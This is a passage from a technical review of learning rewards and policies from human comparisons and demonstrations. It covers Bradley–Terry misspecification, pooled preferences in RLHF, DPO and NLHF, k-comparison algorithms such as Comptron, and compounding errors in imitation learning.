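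One source of this sensitivity is a nearly flat reward. Under Bradley–Terry, people prefer y to y′ 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the order. If the rewards really are that close, choosing the wrong order loses almost nothing, and a measure that ignores scale exaggerates the problem. But a preference rate near 50% can also come from someone who chooses carelessly when the rewards differ a lot, and the data don't distinguish the two cases.

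Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling a reward moves its parameters a long way without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have parameters that are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that the earlier work assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and relies on a log-concavity condition that is hard to interpret.

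The two groups studied some of the same biases but reached opposite conclusions, largely because they allowed different rewards. Hong and colleagues' learner knew everything about the reward except one number, so the reward could not include large hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate's main results let the reward be any function of states and actions. They acknowledge that a narrower reward class might avoid some of their negative results, but only if it still contains the true reward. The more reassuring evidence therefore depends on the reward class containing the true reward, which is the assumption a designer would most like to drop.

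### Options the person did not have

A behaviour model also assumes a set of options that the person was choosing from. Comparisons have an advantage here. Freedman, Shah and Dragan observe in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that the options in a comparison are the two that the person compares, whereas a learner watching a demonstration has to guess what else the person could have done.

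A person may still overlook an option they can see. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one. If a robot assumes the shopper considered both, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues tested which wrong guesses about a person's options do the most harm. They simulated people choosing routes in four gridworlds, with 24 cases for each type of error. For each case they calculated regret, which is the reward the robot would have earned had it known the person's real options, minus the reward it did earn. A negative regret means the error helped.

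| Is the best option open to the person? | Robot's error about the options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some false options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some false options | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the typical mistake didn't change what the robot did. The large mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the highest being 24.7. Only the type of error in that row allows the reversal described earlier, in which the robot concludes that the person's choice is the worst one available.

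Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other exactly. If the person would choose the same thing from either of two sets of options, swapping the person's real set with the robot's assumed set reverses the sign of the regret. When both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. The results suggest that a designer in doubt should assume too many options rather than too few. But the sets were chosen at random, and a natural bias in the options a person considers can still do harm. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and its regret was 0.67.

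### Can a learner infer the behaviour model too?

According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner can't recover both the reward and the behaviour model from a single dataset by looking for the simplest combination of the two. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't let the learner replace a risky fixed behaviour model with one inferred from the same data.

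People's choices alone cannot confirm that they tend to choose what they value, so the learner has to assume it. Someone who always picks the option with the highest reward u makes the same choices as someone who always picks the option with the lowest reward −u. The second description is hardly more complicated than the first, but it gives the person opposite values. The same ambiguity arises in the Bradley–Terry model if the consistency parameter β can be negative, because multiplying both β and the rewards by −1 leaves the probability of every answer unchanged.

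Outside knowledge about people's biases would therefore be valuable. Hong and colleagues cite Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that a learner can infer the reward better from an irrational expert than from an optimal one if the expert's type of irrationality is known. They also cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

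### Answers from many people

So far, one person with one reward has made all the comparisons. In practice, developers usually pool comparisons from many people who disagree, and fit a single reward to them. Gölz and colleagues study whether a system trained on the pooled comparisons serves people well on average. In their model, each person assigns each possible response to a prompt a reward between 0 and 1, and compares responses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards and the same β as everyone else.

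A method's *distortion* is the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve half the average reward that was possible.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = β / (4σ(β) − 2),

where σ(β) is the chance that a person prefers an answer worth 1 to an answer worth 0. For large β, D is about β/2. Gölz and colleagues suggest 99% as a plausible value for σ(β), which makes β about 4.6 and D about 2.34.

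The proof uses a population whose pooled comparisons hide a strong minority preference. With β = 4.6, for example, 19% of people might value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority nearly always prefers A, and the majority prefers the alternatives by a small margin. These effects cancel, so A wins about half of its comparisons with any other answer. Comparisons between two of the other answers also split evenly, because everyone values them equally. All the answers therefore look alike in the pooled data, even though A has an average reward of 0.19 and the others have about 0.08. A method that uses only this data has to guess, and with many possible answers it will almost always miss A.

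This loss occurs because the logistic curve is steepest near zero and flattens as reward differences grow. A difference ten times as large therefore has much less than ten times the effect on a person's answers. If the probability of each answer rose linearly with the reward difference, the pooled answers would give the average difference directly.

Gölz and colleagues then compare three training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO have the same distortion in their setting. *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival policy, and it does this without fitting a reward. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the starting model, which limits the policies available to every method.

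| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion when the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | Exactly D | Exactly D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D and at most D²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

At β = 4.6, D² is about 5.5.

The proof for NLHF is short. Let U(π) be the average reward of policy π. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, the chance that π beats π′ is at most

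1/2 + β[U(π)/4 − ℓU(π′)], where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best available policy, so the bracket can't be negative when π is the NLHF policy and π′ is the best one. The best policy's average reward is therefore at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times that of the NLHF policy.

RLHF can do much worse because its fitted reward depends on which answers people compare. Suppose β is 4.6 and there are three answers, A, B and C. For 4% of people, B has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. For the other 96%, C has a reward of 1, A about 0.22 and B 0. If C appears in the data 200 times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend mainly on how often each beats C. Both rarely beat C, but B does so slightly more often because the minority prefers it, so B gets a higher score than A. Suppose also that the starting model gives A and B equally often and almost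 never gives C, and that the limit on how much training can change the model prevents it from learning to give C often. RLHF then trains the model to give B, which has an average reward of 0.04, although A would have earned 0.21.

In this example, how often an answer appears in the comparisons differs greatly from how often the starting model gives it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when these frequencies match. They prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed β, if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. They note that this is a concern for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and deliberately compare new and highly ranked language models more often.

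Collecting several answers from each person could help, because patterns within one person's answers could reveal a strong minority preference. RLHF and NLHF don't use these patterns, and the lower bound of D still applies to both. With many repeated answers from each person, a learner could in principle estimate everyone's rewards separately and average them. That average would still depend on assuming that everyone is equally consistent, since a person with a higher β would appear to care more about every choice.

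## What questions to humans would be enough?

A learner can come close to the best model in its class by asking *k-comparisons*, a type of question proposed by Bhatia and colleagues. In each one, the learner picks k situations and two lists of decisions for them, and a person says which list has the higher total reward. A larger k lets the learner measure reward gaps more finely but makes the questions harder to answer.

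### From one situation to all of them

With k = 1, the question is an ordinary pairwise comparison. With k = 2, one question is enough to choose the better model for the car that responds only to red objects, provided that stop signs and post boxes are equally common. The learner asks whether it is better to brake at both a stop sign and a post box or to drive past both. Braking at both earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and driving past both earns 0 + 1 = 1, so the person prefers braking. If the gaps were reversed, the person would prefer driving past both. The answer therefore shows which gap is larger, and so which model is better.

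At other frequencies, the learner needs longer questions. If post boxes are twice as common as stop signs, "brake for red" is the better model only if the stop sign's gap is more than twice the post box's. To find out, the learner must ask about one stop sign and two post boxes together, which is a 3-comparison. If post boxes are twenty times as common, the learner needs a 21-comparison.

In the broadest kind of question, a person directly compares the average rewards of two models across every situation. A learner with a thousand models could find the best one with 999 such questions, by keeping the winner each time. But the person would have to do all the evaluating. Bhatia and colleagues note that for a task with a million images, a person would have to weigh a million decisions at once. The comparison is easy only if the models make few kinds of mistakes. In the car example, the person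 would only have to decide whether 50 needless stops per hundred objects are better than 50 missed stop signs.

A k-comparison is also equivalent to a choice between two gambles in which just one of the k situations will occur, each with probability 1/k. Dividing both totals by k gives the average reward of each gamble, so the list with the higher total is also the better gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices between gambles to prove that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing an average reward. Their method requires gambles with any probabilities, whereas k-comparisons allow only multiples of 1/k.

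### Measuring each gap by halving

Bhatia and colleagues turn these questions into an algorithm, Comptron, for problems with two possible decisions. It estimates the reward gap in each of n sampled situations as a fraction of the largest gap. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying all the gaps by the same number doesn't change which model is best. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Ask an ordinary comparison in every situation to find the right decision.
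2. Use 2-comparisons to find the situation with the largest gap.
3. Set the estimated ratio for every situation to 1, the highest possible value.
4. For each situation, ask whether the ratio is at least the midpoint of the range that is still possible. If it is, keep the estimate. If not, lower the estimate to the midpoint. Do this log₂k − 1 times.

In each question in step 4, the person compares two lists of decisions for k/2 copies of the situation and λ copies of the one with the largest gap. The first list is right only in the k/2 copies, and the second is right only in the λ copies. The person prefers the first list if (k/2) × gap is at least λ × largest gap, so the answer shows whether the ratio of the gap to the largest gap is at least 2λ/k. The learner chooses λ so that 2λ/k equals the midpoint.

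With k = 8, there are two rounds. Suppose that missing a stop sign loses 1, the largest gap, and that driving over a speed bump without braking loses 0.3:

| Round | Which mistakes are worse? | Reward lost | Is the ratio at least the midpoint? | Range afterwards | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four speed bumps or two stop signs | 1.2 against 2 | At least 1/2: no | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Four speed bumps or one stop sign | 1.2 against 1 | At least 1/4: yes | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

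The final estimate is 0.2 too high. Each round halves the range, so the final range is 2/k wide, or 0.25 here. The true ratio is always in the range and the estimate is always the top of the range, so the estimate is never too low and is at most 2/k too high.

For a thousand situations and k = 8, the algorithm needs 1,000 questions to find the right decisions, 999 to find the largest gap and 2,000 to estimate the ratios, for a total of 3,999. Raising k to 64 increases the total to only 6,999, but a single question may then involve 63 situations. In general, the number of questions is of order n log k.

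In the earlier upper bound on excess risk, 2G + ηe, η is the largest overestimate of any gap and e is the share of sampled situations in which the best model errs. Comptron's estimates reduce η to at most 2/k, so not knowing the reward adds at most 2e/k to the bound. If the best model errs in 10% of situations, this term is at most 0.025 for k = 8 and about 0.003 for k = 64, compared with 0.1 for a learner that treats every gap as 1.

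### When people answer wrongly

Comptron also has a version for people who sometimes make mistakes. It asks each question repeatedly and goes by the majority of the answers. If each answer is wrong with probability at most q, where q is below one half, the number of questions grows by a factor of order

log(n log k / δ) / (1 − 2q)²,

where δ is the chance that the procedure fails. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sense of the cost. To get all 3,999 majorities right with 95% confidence, it is enough to ask each question 36 times if q is 10%, 63 times if q is 20% and 565 times if q is 40%.

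A learner that takes the majority answer to a repeated question doesn't need to know how mistakes depend on the reward gap between two options, unlike one that infers the gap from the rate of mistakes. But it does need the mistakes to be independent. A person who misjudges a question once may misjudge it the same way every time, and then the majority answer is wrong too. Asking many different people helps only if they have the same reward and don't all have the same bias.

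People may also answer almost at random when two totals are nearly equal, which pushes q close to one half. A wrong answer then does little harm. If the ratio is 0.499 and the person says it is at least 0.5, the learner searches the wrong half of the range, but correct answers from then on bring the estimate down to just above 0.5.

### How much any learner must lose

Bhatia and colleagues prove that no method can do better than order 1/k on every problem, even if it knows how common each situation is and gets correct answers to every possible k-comparison.

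The construction has two situations, a and b, and two models, each of which is right in only one of them. Any useful question compares copies of a with copies of b, using at most k copies in total. The answer depends only on whether the ratio of b's gap to a's is above or below a fraction whose numerator and denominator add up to at most k. No such fraction lies strictly between 1 − 1/k and 1, so if a has a gap of 1, the learner can't tell apart any two gaps for b in that range.

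For k = 2, the probabilities of a and b are 6/13 and 7/13, and the gap in b is either 13/14 or 5/7. Counting a wrong decision as zero, the models earn:

| Gap in b | Model right in a | Model right in b | Loss from choosing the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13/14 | 6/13 | 1/2 | 1/26 |
| 5/7 | 6/13 | 5/13 | 1/13 |

A learner that always chooses the model that is right in a loses 1/26 if the gap in b is 13/14. One that always chooses the other model loses 1/13 if the gap is 5/7. Choosing at random helps a little, because a learner that two-thirds of the time picks the model that is right in a has an expected loss of 1/39 in both cases. No learner can guarantee a smaller expected loss. For general k, the two losses are 1/(12k + 2) and 1/(6k + 1), so they shrink in proportion to 1/k, like the upper bound.

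Because the construction has to work for every k, it understates the difficulty for k = 2. Suppose again that post boxes are twice as common as stop signs and that missing a stop sign loses 1. All possible 2-comparisons together establish only that the post box's gap is smaller than the stop sign's, so the post box's gap could be anywhere between 0 and 1. "Brake for red" is better by almost 1/3 if that gap is close to 0, and "ignore red" is better by almost 1/3 if it is close to 1. Any learner therefore has an expected excess risk of nearly 1/6 or more under one of these rewards.

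More decisions per situation could allow shorter questions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) cites a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking reward differences by size determines the rewards up to a linear transformation. For example, suppose a car can also slow down at a stop sign, and a person judges slowing down to be exactly halfway in value between driving on and braking. The learner can then compare the post box's gap with the step from driving on to slowing down. This 2-comparison shows whether the post box's gap is at least half the stop sign's, which would otherwise take three situations. But this works only if some situation offers a decision of the right value.

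### Easy problems that Comptron gets wrong

Comptron is optimal up to a constant factor in the worst case, but it can fail on problems where people's answers are enough to choose correctly. With k = 2, it does no halving and estimates every ratio as 1. If stop signs and post boxes are equally common, it can't choose between the car's two models, even though the answer to one of its questions has already shown which gap is larger. Breaking the tie the wrong way loses 0.45.

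Longer questions don't always prevent this. In Bhatia and colleagues' example, worked here for k = 16, three situations have gaps of 1, 0.25 and about 0.008. The two with larger gaps each make up 1/24 of all cases. One model is right in both, and the other is right only in the common situation with the tiny gap. Comptron compares every gap with the largest, and the smallest ratio it can test is 1/8. It therefore estimates the tiny gap as 0.125, chooses the wrong model and loses about 0.045. Comparing the tiny gap with the middle one would have shown that the tiny gap is less than an eighth of the middle one, which is enough to choose correctly.

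Bhatia and colleagues describe another estimator that avoids such mistakes. It collects answers to every k-comparison about the sampled situations and keeps all the rewards that fit them. It then draws a model at random from the mixture that minimizes the worst-case expected excess risk over those rewards. If one model is best under all of them, the estimator selects it and has no excess risk apart from sampling error. Otherwise, its excess risk depends on how much the choice of best model matters among the rewards that fit. A lower bound of similar form applies to every learner, so the estimator is close to optimal on each problem.

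The number of questions required is of order n^k, where n is the number of situations. For a thousand situations and k = 3, that is about a billion. Comptron never needs more than a few thousand for questions of moderate length. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether a learner could adapt to easy problems by asking fewer questions.

### Do rewards add up?

All these results assume that the reward of a list is the sum of the rewards for its decisions, but people may not judge lists that way. Someone might consider two missed stop signs much more than twice as bad as one, because a second miss suggests that the car is faulty. Their answers about four speed bumps and two stop signs would then not reveal the gap for a single speed bump. Phrasing the question as a gamble avoids this problem, since only one mistake would happen, but it requires people to reason about probabilities.

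*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) provides some evidence against simple addition. When people compared short segments of behaviour, their preferences depended on how good the starting and final states were, as well as on the total reward collected in between. This bears only indirectly on k-comparisons, because the situations in a k-comparison are separate, unlike the steps in a segment, which follow from one another.

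Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tested addition more directly with language models. They asked people which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on just three prompts, in effect a 3-comparison. The same people also chose the better response to each prompt and said how much they would pay to get it instead of the other. Whitfill and Slocum then used the judgments on individual prompts to choose between the models in two ways. Ordinary DPO uses only the choices, so in this simple setting it favours the model that wins on more prompts. Their variant of DPO uses the stated amounts and favours the model with the larger total value.

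The total value matched people's overall preference in 90% of 401 cases, and the number of wins matched it in 83%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the total value was right 92% of the time and the number of wins 33%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when people were indifferent. Adding up the values therefore worked well for lists of three prompts, but the experiment doesn't show whether people could judge lists of 20 or 60. Bhatia and colleagues warn that longer questions may produce noisier and more biased answers.

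### Asking for the size of the gap

A learner could avoid long questions by asking people directly how good each decision is. Bhatia and colleagues reject this because they consider people unreliable at stating rewards as numbers, but the evidence on ratings is more mixed. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers from language models, and the correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.967, close to the maximum of 1. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later rate some pairs again. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

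People can rate answers consistently and still get the gaps between them wrong. Everyone might agree that one answer deserves a 5 and another a 4 without meaning that the difference equals the one between a 2 and a 1. A high correlation between people's ratings also doesn't show that they use the same scale. If one person's ratings are always half as far apart as another's, the two sets correlate perfectly, but a learner that pools them would give the second person twice as much influence.

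Whitfill and Slocum ask people for amounts of money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one if each extra dollar has the same value to a person. They prove that the learner finds the best model in any class if that assumption holds and it gets accurate answers about every pair of responses. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and the people who made them reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time for each question. But no one paid the amounts they stated, and people may state amounts that they wouldn't spend.

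Whitfill and Slocum also trained language models on these judgments. On new prompts, the model trained with the amounts gave the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and the model trained without them 51.1%. Weighting each prompt by the stated amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On prompts where the responses differed mainly in style, the model trained with the amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. It seems to have given up some minor improvements for more important ones, as a learner should when it can't get everything right.

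### Slight and clear preferences

Saying whether a preference is slight or clear takes less effort than naming an amount, but it may also provide less information. Kaufmann and colleagues developed a method that needs only a ranking of preferences by strength. Within a group of comparisons, such as those made by one person, it trains the reward model to predict larger reward differences for stronger preferences. They tried three indicators of strength on a dataset of human choices between language-model responses and measured accuracy on a separate benchmark for reward models.

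Labels of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry method, a gain that could easily be chance. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the labels helped little because people's reports are noisy and because the method can use the labels only when a group contains both. Using agreement among four people raised accuracy by 3 points. Response time performed poorly, perhaps because people also had to fill in other information about each comparison.

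People can, however, agree as much about a trivial improvement as about an important one. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. A learner that measures the strength of a preference by agreement would give these two improvements about the same weight.

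*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) checked how stable such judgments are by having ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to about 74% when they had called the response "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The labels may therefore contain some information about how strong a preference is, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The paper tests its models only on the "much better" judgments.

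If all the changes of mind came from independent slips, a repeat rate of 68% would mean people were wrong about 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At that rate, the robust version of Comptron would need 63 answers to each question in the earlier example, or about 250,000 in total. And these people were comparing two responses to a single query, which is probably easier than weighing several situations at once.

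### Choosing between gambles

Gambles have the strongest theoretical basis of these methods, but people's answers to them vary a lot. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of willingness to take risks. Behavioural measures, which mostly ask people to choose between options with uncertain payoffs, had an average reliability of 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation between people's scores reflected real differences rather than random error. People's own descriptions of their attitude to risk had an average reliability of 0.61. Different measures agreed poorly with one another.

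These results are weak by the usual standards. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.8 as a good correlation between repeated tests and 0.5 as the minimum correlation between two measures of the same thing. But the studies Bagaïni and colleagues reviewed measured how people differ in their attitude to risk. If people have similar attitudes, reliability can be low even when each person answers fairly consistently. A learner needs less precision to find out whether a stop sign matters more than a post box, because the answer may be clear to almost everyone.

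### Comparing whole models by their mistakes

When a reward depends only on how often a model makes each kind of mistake, people can compare whole models without going through every situation. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) studies models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has cancer. A person sees how often each of two models raises false alarms and misses real cases, then says which model is better. If all false alarms are equally bad, and all misses are equally bad, a binary search can find how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

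This method avoids the limit of order 1/k because each question summarizes all the situations and a single number determines every gap. It doesn't work for an unrestricted reward, because some missed cancers may then be far worse than others, and the counts don't show which ones a model misses.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the method with ten people. The participants saw charts of the mistakes that two cancer tests would make per hundred patients and chose the test they would want their doctor to use. Judging by these choices, a missed cancer counted between about 2 and 31 times as much as a false alarm, depending on the person. Each person then made 15 more choices, and their ratio predicted at least 87% of them for nine participants and 73% for the other.

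None of the participants could state the cost ratio with full confidence when asked directly, and they agreed that comparing the charts was easier. But the study doesn't show how much the search contributed. All ten considered missed cancers worse than false alarms, so a rule that always picks the test with fewer misses might have predicted many of the same choices. Ali and colleagues did not test such a rule.

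## Does acting in the environment help when decisions follow one another?

A learner that acts in the environment can see what its mistakes lead to, but not how much people mind the results. When decisions don't affect one another, a mistake has no later consequences, so all that matters is how much people mind the mistake itself. In driving or writing, an early mistake changes the situations that come later, and much of the harm may occur in those situations.

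### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a car makes 100 decisions per trip and, on roads the expert has driven, gets one in a thousand wrong. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, it averages 0.1 wrong decisions per trip. But a mistake may put it in the wrong lane, where the expert never drove, so it has no demonstrations to follow. If every later decision is then wrong too, the average rises to about 4.9. On trips of 200 decisions it is about 18.8, so doubling the trip length nearly quadruples the number of wrong decisions. Researchers call these *compounding errors*.

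Language models face the same problem, because each token (a word or part of one) that they write becomes part of the input for the next. For such sequences, likelihood maximization becomes *next-token prediction*, which adds up the log-likelihood of each token given the expert's earlier ones. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when no model in the class matches the expert. It compares the squared distance between the trained model's sequences and the expert's with the squared distance for the closest model in the class. The ratio of the first to the second, apart from sampling error, is the *approximation factor*.

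If the policy class contains the expert's policy, the sampling error depends on the size of the class and the number of demonstrations, but not on the length H of the sequences. If it doesn't, the approximation factor of next-token prediction can grow in proportion to H, and can be infinite if some models assign probability zero to tokens that the expert uses.

An invented example with two models shows why length matters. For each prompt, the expert always gives the same answer, H tokens long.

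- Model A reproduces the expert's answer on 99% of prompts. On the other 1%, it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of only 10%.
- Model B makes one mistake on every prompt. It gives a single crucial token a probability of 10% and predicts all the others perfectly.

Each poorly predicted token lowers the log-likelihood by ln 10, or about 2.3. The average reduction is therefore 0.01 × H × 2.3 for model A and 2.3 at any length for model B. When answers are longer than 100 tokens, B has the higher average log-likelihood, so next-token prediction selects it, even though B gives the expert's answer 10% of the time and A gives it 99% of the time.

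Rohatgi and colleagues show that another method, the *ρ-estimator*, keeps the approximation factor below the same constant at every answer length. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to a whole answer and applies a function with values between −1 and 1 to their ratio. Each prompt therefore counts for at most 1, however many tokens a model gets wrong. With answers of 200 tokens, A beats B by about 0.50 per prompt on this measure, so the method chooses A.

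No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can keep the error amplification factor from growing in proportion to H, even with unlimited data. But the proof uses an extreme example, in which the best model's squared distance from the expert is only 2^(−H), so the amplified error is still tiny. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, for a simple family of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of H. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, an algorithm that learns in blocks of K tokens does lower the factor to order H/K, but its running time rises steeply with K.

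*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* claims that all methods limited to recorded demonstrations suffer from compounding errors. The ρ-estimator, which needs no interaction, doesn't contradict this claim, because the two results measure different things. Suppose the best model is a car that errs once in a thousand decisions. It departs from the expert on 9.5% of trips of 100 decisions. Rohatgi and colleagues count that 9.5% as the best model's distance from the expert, which the ρ-estimator doesn't reduce. To do better after a mistake, the car has to learn how to recover from it, and an expert who never makes that mistake doesn't show how.

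### What acting can reveal

A policy's average total reward has two ingredients:

total reward of π = Σ (average number of times π makes decision y in situation x) × u\*(x, y),

where the sum runs over all situations and decisions. A learner can measure the first ingredient by running the policy, in a simulator or in the world. The second depends on people.

Suppose a delivery robot passes two forks in the road and can run only two policies. One takes a wrong turn at the first fork, and the other at the second. The expert turns correctly at both, so the two policies match the demonstrations equally well. By driving both routes, the robot discovers that the first mistake adds one minute and the second adds thirty. If people care only about travel time, this is enough to determine which policy is better. If the shorter detour runs past a school, the robot can observe that too, but driving the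 routes will not show how many minutes of delay people would accept to avoid the school.

The proof that no proper learner can find the best model from demonstrations alone still applies to a learner that can act, unless acting also shows it the reward. This is because the proof covers single decisions, and a single decision is a sequence of length one.

### Matching the expert under every reward in a class

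Since the learner doesn't see the reward, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* asks for a policy that does well under the worst reward in a class R. Let J(π, r) be the average total reward of policy π under reward r, and let π_E be the expert's policy. The learner looks for

min_{π ∈ Π} max_{r ∈ R} [J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)],

where Π is the set of policies it can run. If the maximum is v for the policy it finds, and R contains the true reward, the policy falls short of the expert by at most v.

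This guarantee no longer holds if the true reward lies outside R. Suppose R contains all weighted sums of two features, the car's speed and whether it is near a crossing. The expert spends half the time near crossings, driving at 20 km/h there and at 60 km/h elsewhere. A car that spends the same share of time near crossings but always drives at 40 km/h has the same average for both features. It therefore matches the expert's average reward under every reward in R, even though it passes crossings twice as fast. This is more dangerous, but no reward in R can penalize speed more near crossings than elsewhere.

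If R contains a reward that differs from the true one by at most η for every situation and decision, a weaker guarantee still holds. Over H steps, replacing one reward with the other changes any policy's total by at most Hη, so the shortfall is at most v + 2Hη. With 100 steps and η = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. The rewards must be close everywhere because a learner that makes mistakes visits situations that the expert's data don't cover.

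Designers could make R so large that it can't miss the true reward. Rohatgi and colleagues use a result for problems such as text generation, where each situation includes the full history. If R contains every reward that scores whole sequences between 0 and 1, the worst shortfall equals the *total variation distance* between the policy's sequences and the expert's, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In the example with two language models, this distance is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. The learner must then match everything the expert does, including habits that nobody cares about. If the policy class is too limited to come close, v is large. A small R makes v smaller, but the designers have to know what matters.

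### The cost of exploring

Even if acting shows the learner the true reward, finding a good policy can take too many attempts. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, measures this difficulty by *spanning capacity*, the largest number of situation-decision pairs that the policies in the class can, between them, reach at a single step of any deterministic environment.

Spanning capacity can be much smaller than the number of policies. Suppose all the policies share the same default decision, and each departs from it only in one situation of its own. Their spanning capacity over 20 steps is only 21, however many policies there are, because each can leave the default path at most once. A class that can make every possible sequence of 20 yes-or-no decisions may have a spanning capacity of about a million. Li proves that spanning capacity governs how many samples a learner needs in the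 worst case, even if it can restart a simulator in any situation. A learner that must begin at the start each time can need even more samples.

An expert can remove this dependence on spanning capacity if the learner's class contains the expert's policy. An algorithm called AggreVaTe runs the learner's current policy and asks the expert to evaluate decisions in the situations it reaches. The value of a decision is the total reward that would follow if the expert took over afterwards. The number of questions then grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class.

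If the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, the full difficulty can return. Li sketches a proof using a tree-shaped environment. In a version with 21 steps, the first 19 yes-or-no decisions lead to one of about 500,000 places. In one secret place, the right 20th decision earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns nothing. From every other place, the learner moves to a random room, where it earns 1 if its last decision matches the room's hidden label. The learner's policies are fixed sequences of 20 decisions, and all make the same last decision in every room.

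The expert knows all the labels and can earn 1 from almost anywhere, so it rates all of the first 19 decisions as perfect. These ratings are correct, but they don't help a learner that can't read the labels. Such a learner has to find the secret place or learn the labels, and either can take on the order of a million queries. The class contains a policy that earns as much as the expert by following the sequence that leads to the secret place and making the right decision there. The expert's values are exact and the simulator shows the rewards, so the difficulty comes entirely from exploration.

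Knowing how the environment works would help, because the secret place is the only one that doesn't lead to a random room. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* gives a method for known environments that picks the policy whose situations and decisions most resemble the expert's. The method needs few demonstrations, and its shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But it compares every pair of policies, so a million policies require about 500 billion comparisons.

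### When a limited search is enough

To get a practical algorithm, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* adds a condition called *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. It asks how much the learner loses because its policies can't make the best improvement available. The *advantage* A(x, y) of a decision is the extra total reward from making decision y in situation x and then continuing with the current policy π, compared with following π throughout. The *completeness error* is

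ε_Π = max over π and r of { E[max_y A(x, y)] − max_{π′ ∈ Π} E[A(x, π′(x))] },

where E averages over the situations that the expert visits. The first term is the best improvement that any rule could make, and the second is the best that the class allows. In the tree, no policy in the class can use the labels, so the class misses an improvement worth half the reward in a typical room.

The algorithm, GUITAR, repeats two steps:

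1. It adjusts the reward, within R, to score the expert's behaviour above the learner's.
2. It improves the policy for that reward by placing the learner in chosen situations and working backwards from the last decision.

Placing the learner in useful situations spares it from having to find them by trial and error. With unlimited expert data and H steps, the average shortfall is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R| / n),

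where ε is the error of the policy step and n is the number of repetitions. More computation can shrink the last two terms, but not the first. The first term grows in proportion to H if ε_Π stays constant as tasks become longer. That isn't automatic, because ε_Π can itself be as large as H.

In the earlier two-situation problem, this guarantee can be no better than flipping a coin between the two models, which needs no interaction. There H is 1, and each model is right in only one situation. If the possible gaps are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and R includes mixtures of these two rewards, as the theory requires, then ε_Π is 0.275. The coin flip also loses 0.275 compared with the expert, while the best model loses only 0.05.

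The researchers also acknowledge that their condition doesn't measure whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes, so it doesn't account for the danger of cliff-like tasks, in which one mistake is final.

### Where the learner should practise

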